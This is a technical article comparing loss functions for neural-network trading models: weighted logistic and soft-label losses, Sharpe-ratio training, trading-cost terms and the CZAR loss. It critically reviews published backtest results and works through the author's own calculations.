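The slope is zero when σ(f) = G/(G + L), so f = log(G/L). This gives the earlier values of 0.18 for bet A (G = 0.75, L = 0.625) and -0.29 for bet B (G = 0.9, L = 1.2). For any bet, log(G/L) is positive when G > L and negative when G < L, so f has the same sign as the mean return, G - L.

The size of the output is also useful, unlike the size of the tanh output. The position 2σ(f) - 1 works out to (G - L)/(G + L), the mean return divided by the mean absolute return, which is 0.09 for bet A and -0.14 for bet B.

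But σ(f) is not the probability of a rise. For bet B, σ(f) is 0.43, while the true probability is 0.90. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) describes the same effect for classifiers in general. The more heavily a developer weights one class, the further the best prediction moves from the true probability. With weights of 99 to 1, the best prediction strongly favours the more heavily weighted class unless that class is very unlikely.

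Li, Cheng and colleagues also measure r as a log return, which gives a 100% rise and a 50% fall the same weight, even though a trader with a full position gains twice as much from the rise as they lose from the fall. Hourly returns are far smaller, but the discrepancy adds up because the average log return is below the average return by about half the variance. For a stock with an annual volatility of 40%, the difference is 8 percentage points a year. By the author's calculation, a constant forecaster trained on log returns would sell this stock short even if its expected return were 5% a year.

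### A test of the weighted loss

The WaveLSFormer paper contains no trading results for the weighted loss. Guo and Qiu (2025), in *Pursuing Top Growth with Novel Loss Function*, tested a version with five labels, from "strong sell" (a fall of 3% or more) to "strong buy" (a rise of 3% or more). They multiplied cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, by the absolute return, capped at 50%. They scored each stock by averaging -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, weighted by the network's five outputs.

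They trained small convolutional networks on US stocks, retrained them every 20 trading days, and each day held the ten stocks with the highest scores. For comparison, they trained the same architecture with unweighted cross-entropy and with MSE, adjusting the learning rate and regularisation slightly. The last column for each period shows a strategy that buys the best-ranked tenth of stocks and shorts the worst-ranked tenth.

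| Loss | 2005–2010: return | Sharpe, top ten | Sharpe, best minus worst tenth | 2019–2024: return | Sharpe, top ten | Sharpe, best minus worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 37.6% | 0.97 | 0.31 | 61.7% | 1.18 | 0.13 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 17.7% | 0.56 | -0.19 | 33.7% | 0.79 | -0.17 |
| MSE | 48.1% | 0.97 | 0.80 | 53.9% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| All stocks equally | 10.5% | 0.41 | | 16.4% | 0.68 | |

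Weighting beat plain cross-entropy on every measure in both periods, as the theory predicts. The top-ten Sharpe ratio was about 0.4 higher with weighting in each period. Each period covers a little over five years, so a gap of this size would be about one standard error if the two strategies' returns had a correlation of 0.5.

The weighted loss shows no such pattern against MSE, which tied with it on the Sharpe ratio in the first period and ranked stocks better overall in both. Guo and Qiu suggest that MSE earned more in 2005–2010 because traders had not yet overused it, but noise would explain the difference just as well. Their significance tests compare each strategy with the market, not one loss with another. They also kept the same stocks throughout each period and chose them partly by trading volume over the whole period, so hindsight may have inflated all the returns.

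The five labels add another distortion. A return of exactly 1% counts as "hold" and contributes nothing to the score, so a constant forecaster would give bet A a score of -0.45 even though the bet should be bought.

### Soft labels

Li, Cheng and colleagues argued that rare extreme returns dominate the gradient of the weighted logistic loss, and that a label of exactly 0 or 1 is too definite for an hour in which the price barely moved. The first is a real problem, as the rare large falls in bet B showed. The second objection seems weak, because the weight |r| already makes an hour with so small a price change count for almost nothing.

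They therefore replaced the labels with

y = σ(k·r)

and trained on the cross-entropy -y·log σ(f) - (1 - y)·log(1 - σ(f)). A return of zero has a label of 0.5. They chose k = 45, which gives a 5% rise a label of about 0.9, and used this value for every industry. The loss needs no extra weight because the label already reflects the size of the return.

The gradient with respect to f is σ(f) - y. For a network that starts near f = 0, each hour's pull on the output is therefore about y - 0.5. The table compares this pull with that of the weighted logistic loss, using a 1% return as the unit for both.

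| Size of return | Soft label for a rise | Pull, weighted logistic | Pull, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.511 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.611 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 0.755 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 0.905 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 12% | 0.996 | 12 | 4.5 |

The two losses start out almost the same for ordinary hourly returns and differ only for large ones. Under soft labels, a return of any size counts at most about 4.5 times as much as a 1% return.

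This limit changes the decision on bet B. The best constant output f makes σ(f) equal to the average label. For bet A, the average label is 0.75 × 0.611 + 0.25 × 0.245 = 0.519, so the forecaster correctly buys. For bet B, it is 0.9 × 0.611 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.550, so the forecaster buys again and loses 0.3% on average. Using log returns changes these averages by only about 0.001.

Soft labels do make the estimate less noisy. By the earlier formula, 100 outcomes of bet B carry about as much information as 63 equally weighted ones, compared with 29 for the weighted loss. Li, Cheng and colleagues say the softer treatment of extremes improves stability, but it also makes a forecaster too likely to accept a small risk of a large loss.

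The size of k controls this trade-off. When k is small, the label is close to a straight line in r, and the average label is above 0.5 almost exactly when the mean return is positive. By the author's calculation, a forecaster trained with any k below about 17 buys bet A and sells bet B short. When k is very large, the labels approach 0 and 1, and the forecaster learns only the direction of the return. If returns are symmetric around their mean, every k gives the right sign, so the choice of k matters mainly for skewed returns.

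Soft labels are also closer to MSE than they look. When f and k·r are both small, the loss equals

(f - k·r)²/8

plus terms that don't depend on f. This is the squared error of a forecast of 45 times the return. The approximation is good for a 1% return, whose label is 0.611 against 0.6125 on the straight line. Training on soft labels is therefore roughly the same as training with MSE on rescaled returns, with the extremes squeezed. Guo and Qiu mention capping the returns as a remedy for outliers under MSE, and by this argument a capped MSE should perform about as well as soft labels. Neither study tested it against them.

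### The test on renewable energy

Li, Cheng and colleagues compared soft labels with ordinary MSE and MAE. They used hourly US share prices from one industry, renewable energy, between October 2020 and October 2025. They trained on 5,292 hours, validated on the next 756 and tested on the last 1,512. The network trades a single target asset and uses related stocks only as inputs. They kept the architecture and optimisation the same, switched off a term that rewards a high Sharpe ratio, and repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

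| Loss | Return over the test period | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 7.8% ± 3.9 | 0.586 ± 0.275 |
| MAE | 12.5% ± 6.1 | 0.899 ± 0.355 |
| Soft labels | 37.7% ± 4.5 | 1.943 ± 0.311 |

The paper's Sharpe ratios are almost certainly annualised, although its text describes them as not annualised. An hourly ratio of 1.943 would be about 79 when annualised, which is implausibly high.

The differences are large compared with the spread across seeds (the figure after each ±). But as in the tests by Kar and colleagues, this spread does not include market luck, because all thirty networks traded the same asset over the same period of about a year. If the strategies' returns have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between two Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 1, so soft labels beat MSE by 1.4 standard errors and MAE by 1.0.

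The comparison may also have put MSE at a disadvantage. The formulas suggest that the regression networks predicted raw log returns, which are tiny. For equivalent forecasts, the soft-label loss is about 250 (45²/8) times as large as the squared error. The training objective also included penalties that shape the wavelet filters, so MSE would have had about 250 times less influence relative to those penalties. Multiplying the returns by 45 before training with MSE would have been a fairer test.

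The paper also compares training on soft labels alone with training on the full objective in six industries, and the results cast doubt on its figures. In five of the industries, soft labels alone give 0.85 times the return and 0.70 times the Sharpe ratio of the full objective, to within rounding. In all six, the spread across seeds is 12% of the average return and 16% of the average Sharpe ratio. Independent training runs on different stocks would be very unlikely to produce such constant proportions. The soft-label result for renewable energy is the same one that appears in the loss comparison, so it needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

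Li, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they left out trading costs. A return of 37.7% over 1,512 hours is about 0.021% an hour. At a cost of 0.1% per full-sized trade, the strategy would lose all its profit if its position changed by an average of 0.21 of full size per hour.

### From the network's output to a trade

The soft-label loss ends with σ(f), but trading requires several more steps. WaveLSFormer's trading rule works as follows:

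1. Convert the output into a raw position, w = 2σ(f) - 1.
2. Divide w by the average of |w| over the validation period.
3. Stay out if the result is between -0.01 and 0.01, which is called a dead zone.
4. Clip anything beyond -1 or +1 to a full position.

The rescaling in step 2 makes losses easier to compare, because models with small outputs and models with large outputs then take positions of about the same size. The Bitcoin test of GMADL lacked such a step, and its RMSE model rarely traded. But rescaling discards some of what the network learned about position size. A constant forecaster trained on soft labels has a raw position of 0.04 on bet A and 0.10 on bet B. Dividing each position by its own average turns both into full positions, including the one on the losing bet.

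Clipping also makes the rule closer to all-or-nothing. The author calculates that if the raw positions follow a bell curve centred on zero, the rule trades at full size 42% of the time. The average position size is then about 0.70, although Li, Cheng and colleagues state that it should be close to 1.

A small change in the loss can therefore cause a large change in profit. Suppose the average |w| in the validation period was 0.02. An output of f = -0.04 then leads to a full short position, and f = +0.04 leads to a full long one. In an hour when the price rises 1%, switching from the short position to the long one lowers the soft-label loss only from 0.698 to 0.689, but changes the return from -1% to +1%.

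Li, Cheng and colleagues attribute this kind of jump to the threshold in the rule. As printed, though, the rule's dead zone changes the position by only 0.01 at its edge. The rule is so steep because it divides by a small average. Li, Cheng and colleagues also point out that cross-entropy treats all hours roughly equally, while profit depends on a few large moves, so a model can improve its predictions for many hours with small moves without earning more.

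### Choosing a checkpoint by profit

Because of this gap, they use the soft-label loss only to compute gradients. They keep the training checkpoint with the highest return on the validation data under the full trading rule, and choose hyperparameters the same way. Selection needs no gradient, so the dead zone and clipping aren't a problem.

Selecting checkpoints by validation profit can also correct a bias in the loss. On a long validation sample, a checkpoint that buys bet B will usually lose money, and one that sells it short will usually make money. Over 756 independent outcomes of bet B, buying has only about a 2% chance of making a total profit. But selection can only pick from the networks that training produced, and training on soft labels pushes them all towards buying.

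Real trading signals are much weaker than the one in bet B. The validation period covers about half a year, so an annualised Sharpe ratio measured on it has a standard error of about 1.4. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, gives a formula for how far luck raises the best of several such ratios when all the strategies are equally good. If every strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero and their results are independent, the expected best ratio is about 2.2 among 10 strategies and about 3.6 among 100. As with MADL's epochs, the real effect is smaller because checkpoints from one run are not independent.

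This inflates the validation result but not the result on separate test data, and the chosen checkpoint may be no better for the trader than the others. Pav compared ways to correct the inflated figure and found that a James-Stein estimator, which pulls the best result towards the average of all the results, did best across many realistic settings. The pull is stronger when the results differ by little more than noise would produce.

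For example, suppose ten independent checkpoints have an average validation Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the best has 3.0, and the squared distances from the average add up to 20. The noise variance for half a year is 2. The estimator multiplies the best checkpoint's lead over the average by 1 - (10 - 2) × 2/20 = 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.0. It shrinks every checkpoint's distance from the average by the same proportion, so the same checkpoint still ranks first.

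Li, Cheng and colleagues added a penalty to guard against overfitting, but it acts on the training data. It applies when the profit on a batch exceeds a rate of 100% a year, and it grows with the square of the excess. As printed, the penalty formula adds up the market's returns and leaves out the positions, so it could not affect the network. The code presumably uses the strategy's returns. Of the seven penalty strengths they tried, the medium ones gave the best validation results, with a training profit of about 600% over what they describe as a four-year period, or 63% a year.

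However, the penalty doesn't distinguish skill from luck. For a batch of 64 hours, the limit is a profit of about 2.7%. Even with no skill, a strategy with an annual volatility of 16%, roughly what the soft-label results imply, would exceed that limit in about one batch in five. The penalty also doesn't address luck in the validation period, which the researchers used to set the position scale, choose hyperparameters and pick the checkpoint.

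*Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) shows that selecting a trading rule by its past performance can fail badly when the data contains no pattern to exploit. On an artificial random walk, the best version of a simple buy-and-hold rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 over the 400 days used to select it and about -1.02 afterwards. Comparing neighbouring settings can help detect this problem. For another rule, the Sharpe ratio jumped between neighbouring settings on a random walk but varied smoothly on a series where profitable settings existed. A checkpoint that earns far more than those saved just before and after it is similarly suspect.

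Selecting models by their validation Sharpe ratio has had mixed results in real markets. In *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026), the two reinforcement learning models with the highest validation ratios on Tesla stock also earned the most in the test, 52.6% and 55.0%. On Bitcoin, the model with the highest validation ratio, 2.11, lost 23.2% and came third, while the only model to make money had a ratio of 1.87. Both assets were in a rising market during the validation period. Two assets and a handful of models are too few to show how often this selection method works.

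*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022) also warns that trading agents tend to overfit a single validation period, because it represents only one market situation. It estimates the probability that each agent is overfitted and rejects agents for which that probability is too high. *CLaC@FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* recommends choosing models by their results over several successive validation windows that include rising, falling and flat markets. Its developers did not do this, because retraining for every window took too much computing time.

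## Training on the Sharpe ratio of smooth positions

Instead of using the Sharpe ratio only to choose among trained networks, a developer can train on it directly. A tanh curve turns the network's output f into a position, w = tanh(γf), and the loss is the negative of the Sharpe ratio over a batch of trades:

-mean(w·r) / standard deviation(w·r)

The tanh loss on average profit pushes every position towards full size. Dividing average profit by the standard deviation of profit encourages smaller positions where the risk is high.

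The idea is older than deep learning. In 1998 Moody and Saffell trained a linear network to choose each month between buying the S&P 500, selling it short and staying out. Over 1970–1994 the network had a Sharpe ratio of 0.83 after costs, compared with 0.34 for buying and holding. Moody and Saffell argued in *Learning to trade via direct reinforcement* (2001) that the method removes the need for a forecasting model. *Deep Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (Zhang, Zohren and Roberts, 2020) applied it to an LSTM that divides money among four market indices.

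### The position this loss teaches

Let m be the mean profit per trade and s the mean squared profit, so that the Sharpe ratio is m/√(s - m²). Raising the position w slightly on a trade with return r changes the ratio in proportion to

r·(s - m·w·r)

At the best position, this expression averages zero for every x, the information the network sees. That gives s·E[r|x] = m·w·E[r²|x]. Since s and m are the same for all trades, the best position is proportional to

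E[r|x] / E[r²|x]

*Constructing the Best Trading Strategy* (Maymin and Maymin, 2011) derived the best strategy of this kind for a single asset, and *The Sherman-Morrison-Markowitz Portfolio* (Pav, 2026) proved the result for any number of assets. *The Efficient Use of Conditioning Information in Portfolios* (Ferson and Siegel, 2001) had already solved the closely related problem of finding the lowest variance for a given mean.

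| | Test bet A | Test bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return (%) | 0.125 | -0.3 |
| Mean squared return (%²) | 2.3125 | 15.3 |
| Mean divided by mean square | +0.054 | -0.020 |

Both positions have the right sign. Bet B has the larger expected profit, but its position is only about a third as large because its mean squared return is almost seven times that of bet A. The output therefore mixes expected return with risk. An output of 0.054 could come from an expected return of 0.125% with the risk of bet A, or from one of about 0.83% with the risk of bet B.

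### What is lost by keeping only the sign

Suppose a trader makes one trade a day, meets the two bets equally often and knows which one is on offer. By the author's calculation:

| Rule | Position on A | Position on B | Mean profit | Standard deviation | Annualised Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sized positions | 1 | -0.36 | 0.117% | 1.47% | 1.27 |
| Sign only | 1 | -1 | 0.213% | 2.96% | 1.14 |

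The sign rule earns more per trade but takes twice the risk. The sized positions would earn about 11% more than the sign rule if the trader scaled them up to the same risk.

Maymin and Maymin prove that, when positions are capped, the sign rule has the highest expected return of any strategy. They call its risk-adjusted shortfall economically insignificant for realistic signals when signal and return are normally distributed, but it is not so small as a proportion. For a weak signal on an asset with no average drift, their formula gives the sign rule about 80% of the best possible Sharpe ratio. If the signal has a correlation of 0.03 with daily returns, that is an annualised 0.38 instead of 0.48.

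The loss can be larger when the forecaster is too simple. In the earlier example with five values of x, each return is 5 percentage points above or below its expected value. If a straight line sets the positions, the line with the highest Sharpe ratio crosses zero at x = 1.17, as the least-squares line does. The position at x = 1 is therefore slightly short, although the trader should buy there.

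This mistake hardly matters with sized positions, because the position is so small. The Sharpe ratio per trade is 0.191, which is higher than the 0.179 of a full-size rule that gets all five signs right. If the deployed rule keeps only the sign, the slight short becomes a full one and the ratio drops to 0.138. So for a developer who intends to trade at full size, the Sharpe loss doesn't correct the mistake that squared error makes here, whereas the tanh loss on average profit does.

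### Scale, sums and small batches

Doubling every position doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of profit, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. The developer therefore has to set the overall scale separately, for example by choosing a target volatility. The steepness γ also matters less than when training on average profit, since the network can shrink its outputs into the straight part of the tanh curve without penalty.

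Because of the same property, the loss is again a flat step if the forecaster can only output a constant. On bet A, every long position has a Sharpe ratio of 0.082 per trade and every short position has -0.082, whatever its size, so the gradient is zero on both sides of zero. A network can learn the positions +0.054 and -0.020 only up to a common factor, and only from both bets together.

That comparison has to happen within a batch, because the ratio does not split into a sum over single trades. If each batch held only bet A or only bet B, the loss would not make the position on B smaller. Similarly, when a batch of real data covers 64 consecutive days that are all calm or all turbulent, the loss does little to reduce the network's positions in turbulent periods. Shuffling the days helps, and so does dividing each position by the asset's recent volatility before computing profit.

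Small batches also make the estimated Sharpe ratio noisy. Zhang and colleagues and the E-TRENDS study below both use batches of 64. For 64 days, an annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2, so a strategy with a true ratio of 1 loses money in about 31% of such batches. In those batches m is negative, so the term -m·w·r in the expression above changes sign and the gradient pushes the model towards more risk. This should mostly average out over many batches, but it slows learning.

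Moody and Saffell dealt with this by using the "differential Sharpe ratio". They keep running averages of profit and squared profit and measure how much the latest trade changes the Sharpe ratio. In the version given in *An Automated FX Trading System Using Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Dempster and Leemans, 2004), the gradient has the same form as the expression above, with the running averages in place of m and s. The system can then learn from one trade at a time.

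There is also an ordinary sum with the same solution, by the author's own working:

average of (1 - w·r)²

For each x, the loss is smallest at w = E[r|x]/E[r²|x]. If the network can freely rescale its positions, the lowest loss it can reach is 1 - m²/s, which falls as the Sharpe ratio rises. Each trade contributes its own term, so a small batch gives a noisy but unbiased gradient. The constant 1 in the loss fixes the scale of the positions.

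### The same networks under four losses

Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, give the most useful comparison. They traded 88 futures contracts from 1995 to 2015 and retrained every five years. Four kinds of network each learned from four losses. Under the Sharpe and average-profit losses, the networks output a tanh position directly. Under MSE and the up-or-down logistic loss, the trader used only the sign of the forecast. All positions were divided by recent volatility. The table gives Sharpe ratios before costs:

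| Network | Sharpe loss | Average profit | MSE | Logistic, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.30 |
| Two-layer | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| WaveNet (convolutional) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| LSTM | 2.80 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

With about 21 years of data, each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.22. The Sharpe-trained LSTM's lead over the same network trained on average profit is far too large for market luck to explain. As the theory predicts, the LSTM led because it took less risk. It earned 4.5% a year with 1.6% volatility, while the network trained on average profit earned 5.4% with 4.6% volatility.

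For the other three networks, though, the Sharpe and average-profit losses give nearly the same results. The comparison with MSE also changes both the loss and the position sizing. The MSE networks traded on a sign rule that could not vary position size, and part of their deficit may come from that rule.

### E-TRENDS

In *E-TRENDS*, Buchanan and Benhamou (2026) set up what looks like a direct test of an MSE loss against a Sharpe loss, defining both for the same network. They trained the network, an LSTM with two layers of 64 units, on 2005–2025 data from 30 of the largest US companies to predict the next day's change in each stock's trend. In the Sharpe loss, the position is tanh(γ·forecast), and they used the validation data to choose γ = 2 from 1, 2 and 3.

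However, they do not report separate results for the two losses. Their reported 15% reduction in forecast error on new data suggests that at least those results come from training on MSE, because training only on the Sharpe ratio does not push a network's outputs toward the actual change in trend.

The trading results are hard to use for other reasons too. In the introduction, the LSTM raises the Sharpe ratio from -1.58 to -0.05, but in a results table the ratio rises from 0.85 to 1.10. The method charges 2 basis points (0.02%) per full unit of position change, but the Nvidia example mentions 5. Across the 30 stocks, total profit rose from -2.15 to +0.28 times the capital in one stock. Nvidia contributed 1.57, so the other 29 stocks together lost about 1.3.

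### Losses built from profit, drawdown and a modified Sharpe ratio

Khubiyev and colleagues report results separately for each loss. Their data covers 61 cryptocurrencies on the Binance exchange from January 2022 to July 2025. An LSTM set positions once a day, and the researchers adjusted them so that long and short positions cancelled out. The losses included plain profit, the Sharpe ratio and the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall in cumulative profit from an earlier peak.

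Training on the Sharpe loss can lead to two degenerate solutions. Positions can grow without any penalty, and networks can settle on nearly constant positions, which amounts to buying and holding.

To prevent the growth, they multiply the Sharpe term by the average difference between position and return. They note that this difference can turn negative and reverse the direction of training, so they also tried its absolute and squared versions. As printed, even these versions seem to have the opposite effect, because training maximises the product, so a larger deviation improves a profitable network's score.

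Their basic Sharpe loss also differs from the usual ratio because it divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. Doubling all positions therefore roughly halves the ratio instead of leaving it unchanged, so the loss favours small positions. The relative sizes of the positions are the same under both formulas, because any formula that rewards a higher mean and penalises a higher mean square leads to positions proportional to E[r|x]/E[r²|x].

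| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Profit | Turnover per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, logarithmic drawdown loss | 1.76 | 16.2% | 0.17 |
| LSTM, drawdown loss | 1.69 | 15.9% | 0.18 |
| LSTM, modified Sharpe loss | 1.53 | 15.3% | 0.12 |
| LSTM, Sharpe loss | 1.36 | 12.8% | 0.10 |
| LSTM, profit loss | 0.15 | 1.9% | 0.12 |
| LSTM, MSE | -0.46 | -6.0% | 0.22 |
| Linear regression | 2.10 | 29.6% | 1.43 |
| Buy and hold | 0.31 | 24.9% | 0.04 |

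Khubiyev and colleagues conclude that minimising prediction error is the wrong objective, although ordinary linear regression, which minimises squared error, had the highest Sharpe ratio in their results. The ranking of the losses also depends on the network. A simpler feedforward network had a ratio of only 0.11 under the Sharpe loss and 1.29 under the logarithmic drawdown loss. The full results list more than 50 strategies, and each ratio has a standard error of at least 0.5 because the dataset covers three and a half years.

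The backtest excludes trading costs, which overstates performance most for linear regression. At 0.1% per unit of turnover, linear regression's trading costs would be about 0.14% a day, or 52% a year, compared with less than 4% a year for the Sharpe-trained LSTM.

The researchers tried to prevent nearly constant positions by penalizing average daily turnover below 0.3 or above 1.0. The penalty doesn't seem to have worked as intended in this test, since every LSTM trained with it had a turnover between 0.03 and 0.27, below the lower limit. Adding it reduced the Sharpe ratio from 1.36 to 0.76 under the Sharpe loss and from 1.76 to -0.45 under the logarithmic drawdown loss. In a second experiment, where LSTMs learned to weight 20 existing trading signals, the penalty raised the Sharpe ratio under three of four losses, with turnovers between 0.74 and 1.10, but turnover was well above 0.3 even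 without it.

### When it is better not to trade

A trading cost adds a third choice, to do nothing. Suppose the trader pays c for each unit of change in position, starts the day with no position and closes any trade at the end of the day. A full-size trade costs 2c, so it is worthwhile only if the expected return is above 2c or below -2c. The range between these limits is the no-trade band.

With c = 0.1%, the band runs from -0.2% to +0.2%. Bet A has an expected return of 0.125%, which is inside the band, so the trader should not take it. Bet B is outside the band, and selling it short earns 0.1% after costs.

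If the trader can keep a position overnight, doing nothing means keeping the current position, which may not be zero. The cost is then spread over the holding period, so bet A can be worth buying after all.

A forecaster trained with MSE fits easily into this rule because it outputs a predicted return, which the trader can compare with 2c. A Sharpe-trained network does not output a return, so a band in percent has no direct meaning for it. Dempster and Leemans instead let their currency system trade only when its output exceeded a threshold, which they chose by random search on recent trading results. This threshold depended on how well the strategy had done after costs, unlike the small dead zone that WaveLSFormer applied after training.

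### Putting the cost into the loss

The alternative is to subtract the cost from each day's profit during training:

w_t·r_t - c·|w_t - w_(t-1)|

For total profit, the slope with respect to today's position is

r_t - c·sign(w_t - w_(t-1)) + c·sign(w_(t+1) - w_t)

If positions are rising steadily, the two cost terms cancel, because buying more today means buying less tomorrow. If today's position is higher than both yesterday's and tomorrow's, the cost terms add up to -2c, and the gradient lowers the position unless the expected return is above 2c. If today's position is lower than both, the cost terms add up to +2c, and the gradient raises the position unless the expected return is below -2c. Training therefore removes trades whose expected return lies inside the no-trade band.

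Replacing w·r with profit after costs in the Sharpe loss works much the same way, and the ratio still doesn't depend on the scale of the positions, because costs grow in proportion to them. But each batch now has to contain consecutive days, so the developer can no longer mix calm and turbulent periods by shuffling single days. A batch can instead combine several stretches of consecutive days. Because the best decision depends on the current position, Moody and Saffell fed the previous position back into their network as an input.

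Smooth and all-or-nothing positions incur costs at different moments. The table uses γ = 10 and c = 0.1%:

| Change in forecast | Cost with tanh position | Cost with sign rule |
|---|---|---|
| +0.02% to -0.02% | 0.039% | 0.2% |
| +0.05% to +0.10% | 0.030% | 0 |
| +0.3% to -0.3% | 0.199% | 0.2% |

Every adjustment to a smooth position incurs a trading cost, while the sign rule trades only when the forecast crosses zero, but then reverses the whole position. If forecasts hover around zero, the trading costs counted in training on smooth positions will be far below those of the sign rule.

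A smooth position and a randomised trader are also no longer equivalent once trading costs are included. A trader who holds a constant position of 0.2 pays no costs after the first day. A trader who buys with probability 0.6 each day and otherwise sells short has the same average position, but changes direction on 48% of days and pays an average of 0.096% a day.

Lim and colleagues tested the cost term on their best network, the Sharpe-trained LSTM, at 10 basis points. These figures scale every strategy to a volatility of about 15%:

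| Strategy | Annual return after costs | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained without costs | -83.3% | -5.31 |
| LSTM trained with costs | 14.1% | 0.91 |
| Sign of the past year's return | 13.3% | 0.86 |

Before costs, the LSTM had earned 45.1% a year at the same volatility, so its trading costs came to about 128% of capital a year. Including costs in the loss prevented this, but the network then did only slightly better than a simple rule with no training. Much of its original advantage must have come from trades too small or too brief to cover their costs.

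*Spatio-Temporal Momentum* (2023) had mixed results with the same method on US shares. Training on the Sharpe ratio after costs improved a single-layer network at every cost level tested. With the type of network Lim and colleagues used, it reduced turnover but improved results only at a cost of 10 basis points, and made them worse at lower costs. A network that learns to avoid expensive trades may miss profitable ones when trading is cheap.

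Zhang and colleagues left costs out of the training loss and applied them only in the test, which ran from 2011 to April 2020. At a cost of 0.01%, their network had a Sharpe ratio of 1.96, compared with 1.58 for the best fixed allocation among the four indices. At 0.1%, the ratios were 1.40 and 1.30, so the higher cost removed about three quarters of the network's lead.

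## CZAR, a convex loss that punishes forecasts for being too timid

A network trained on the Sharpe ratio outputs a position instead of a predicted return. In *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026) keep the predicted return and change how the loss treats errors. CZAR (Composite Zero-Agnostic Return) heavily penalises forecasts that are too small or have the wrong sign, but very lightly penalises those that are too large in the right direction.

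They object to MSE and MAE because average returns over short periods are close to zero, so a model that always predicts zero has a low error on both. Its error can be lower than that of a noisy model with real skill, even though a constant zero is useless to a trader.

### How a zero forecast can win

Pfeffer and colleagues use a simple model of a forecaster. Returns y follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast is

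ŷ = ρy + noise

The noise is independent of y and has standard deviation σ_N. Here ρ is the strength of the signal, not a correlation. The formula conveniently describes how forecasts and outcomes relate, though no real forecaster can build its forecast from the outcome.

With ρ = 0.1 and σ_N = 0.5, the forecast has the right sign 56.3% of the time, which would be excellent in most markets. The error is the noise minus 0.9y, so the MSE is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. A constant forecast of zero has a lower MSE of 1.

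The two forecasters break even when (1 - ρ)² + σ_N² = 1. Solving for ρ gives the weakest signal that matches the zero forecast, and from it the lowest sufficient directional accuracy:

ρ_min = 1 - √(1 - σ_N²)

break-even directional accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(ρ_min/σ_N)/π

| Noise σ_N | Signal needed, ρ_min | Break-even directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 51.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 58.3% |
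| 0.8 | 0.4 | 64.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |

Above a noise level of 1, no signal is strong enough. Pfeffer and colleagues prove that MSE, MAE and every other symmetric loss that grows with the error share this curve. In their model the error is always normally distributed around zero, so only its spread matters, and all these losses are lower when the spread is narrower.

### Rescaling the forecast

The comparison assumes that nobody rescales the noisy forecast. The scaling factor that minimizes MSE is ρ/(ρ² + σ_N²), or 0.385 in the example. Multiplying every forecast by 0.385 lowers the MSE from 1.06 to 0.96, below the zero forecast's MSE. No forecast changes sign, so a trader using the sign rule makes the same trades.

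This works for any ρ above zero, because the MSE after the best rescaling is 1 minus the squared correlation between forecast and return. By the author's calculation, a forecast with some signal beats a forecast of zero under MSE exactly when it is less than twice its best size. The forecast in the example is 2.6 times its best size, so it does worse than zero. The break-even curve therefore tests for overconfidence as much as for skill.

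A model trained on MSE learns this scale by itself if training goes well. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, show that after the best rescaling, the ratio of the forecasts' standard deviation to that of the returns equals the correlation between the two. Forecasts with a correlation of 0.03 should therefore vary only 3% as much as returns do. A good forecaster produces small forecasts in a market that is hard to predict. Shrinkage alone does not harm a decision that depends only on the forecast's sign, but it does matter for a rule with a fixed threshold, as in the Bitcoin test of GMADL.

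### When small forecasts are a sign of trouble

Stopping training too early can shrink forecasts and also reduce their skill. Gradient boosting, for example, builds a forecast by adding up many small decision trees, each of which corrects part of the remaining error. If each tree corrects 5% of that error, a pattern reaches only 40% of its full size after ten trees. If this were the only pattern, stopping there would leave the forecasts' signs unchanged. But later trees might have found other patterns that could have changed some of the signs.

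A model can also collapse to a constant, so that it always buys or always sells, and rescaling won't help. But a constant forecast may be the right answer. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, points out that if past data contains no information about the average future return, the best forecast under squared loss is exactly zero, and a more flexible model only adds noise around it. On euro-dollar exchange rates, a Transformer had larger errors than a simple linear benchmark in a large majority of test windows.

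The zero forecast is hard to beat on stocks too. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, tested pretrained and newly trained networks on five large US stocks, forecasting up to 20 business days ahead. The forecasts were significantly more accurate than a constant zero for only two combinations of model and stock. They add that rescaling cannot create skill where there is no signal.

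Sometimes there is a signal and MSE training misses part of it. Wan and colleagues trained the same small Transformer on hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks with different losses. One loss was the correlation between forecasts and returns across all the stocks in the same hour, and another combined this correlation with MSE. They then traded on each stock's forecast relative to the average forecast, with no trading costs:

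| Training loss | Spread of forecasts relative to returns | Correlation with returns | Sharpe ratio per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Correlation | 25 | 0.124 | 0.143 |
| Both combined | 1.7 | 0.126 | 0.170 |

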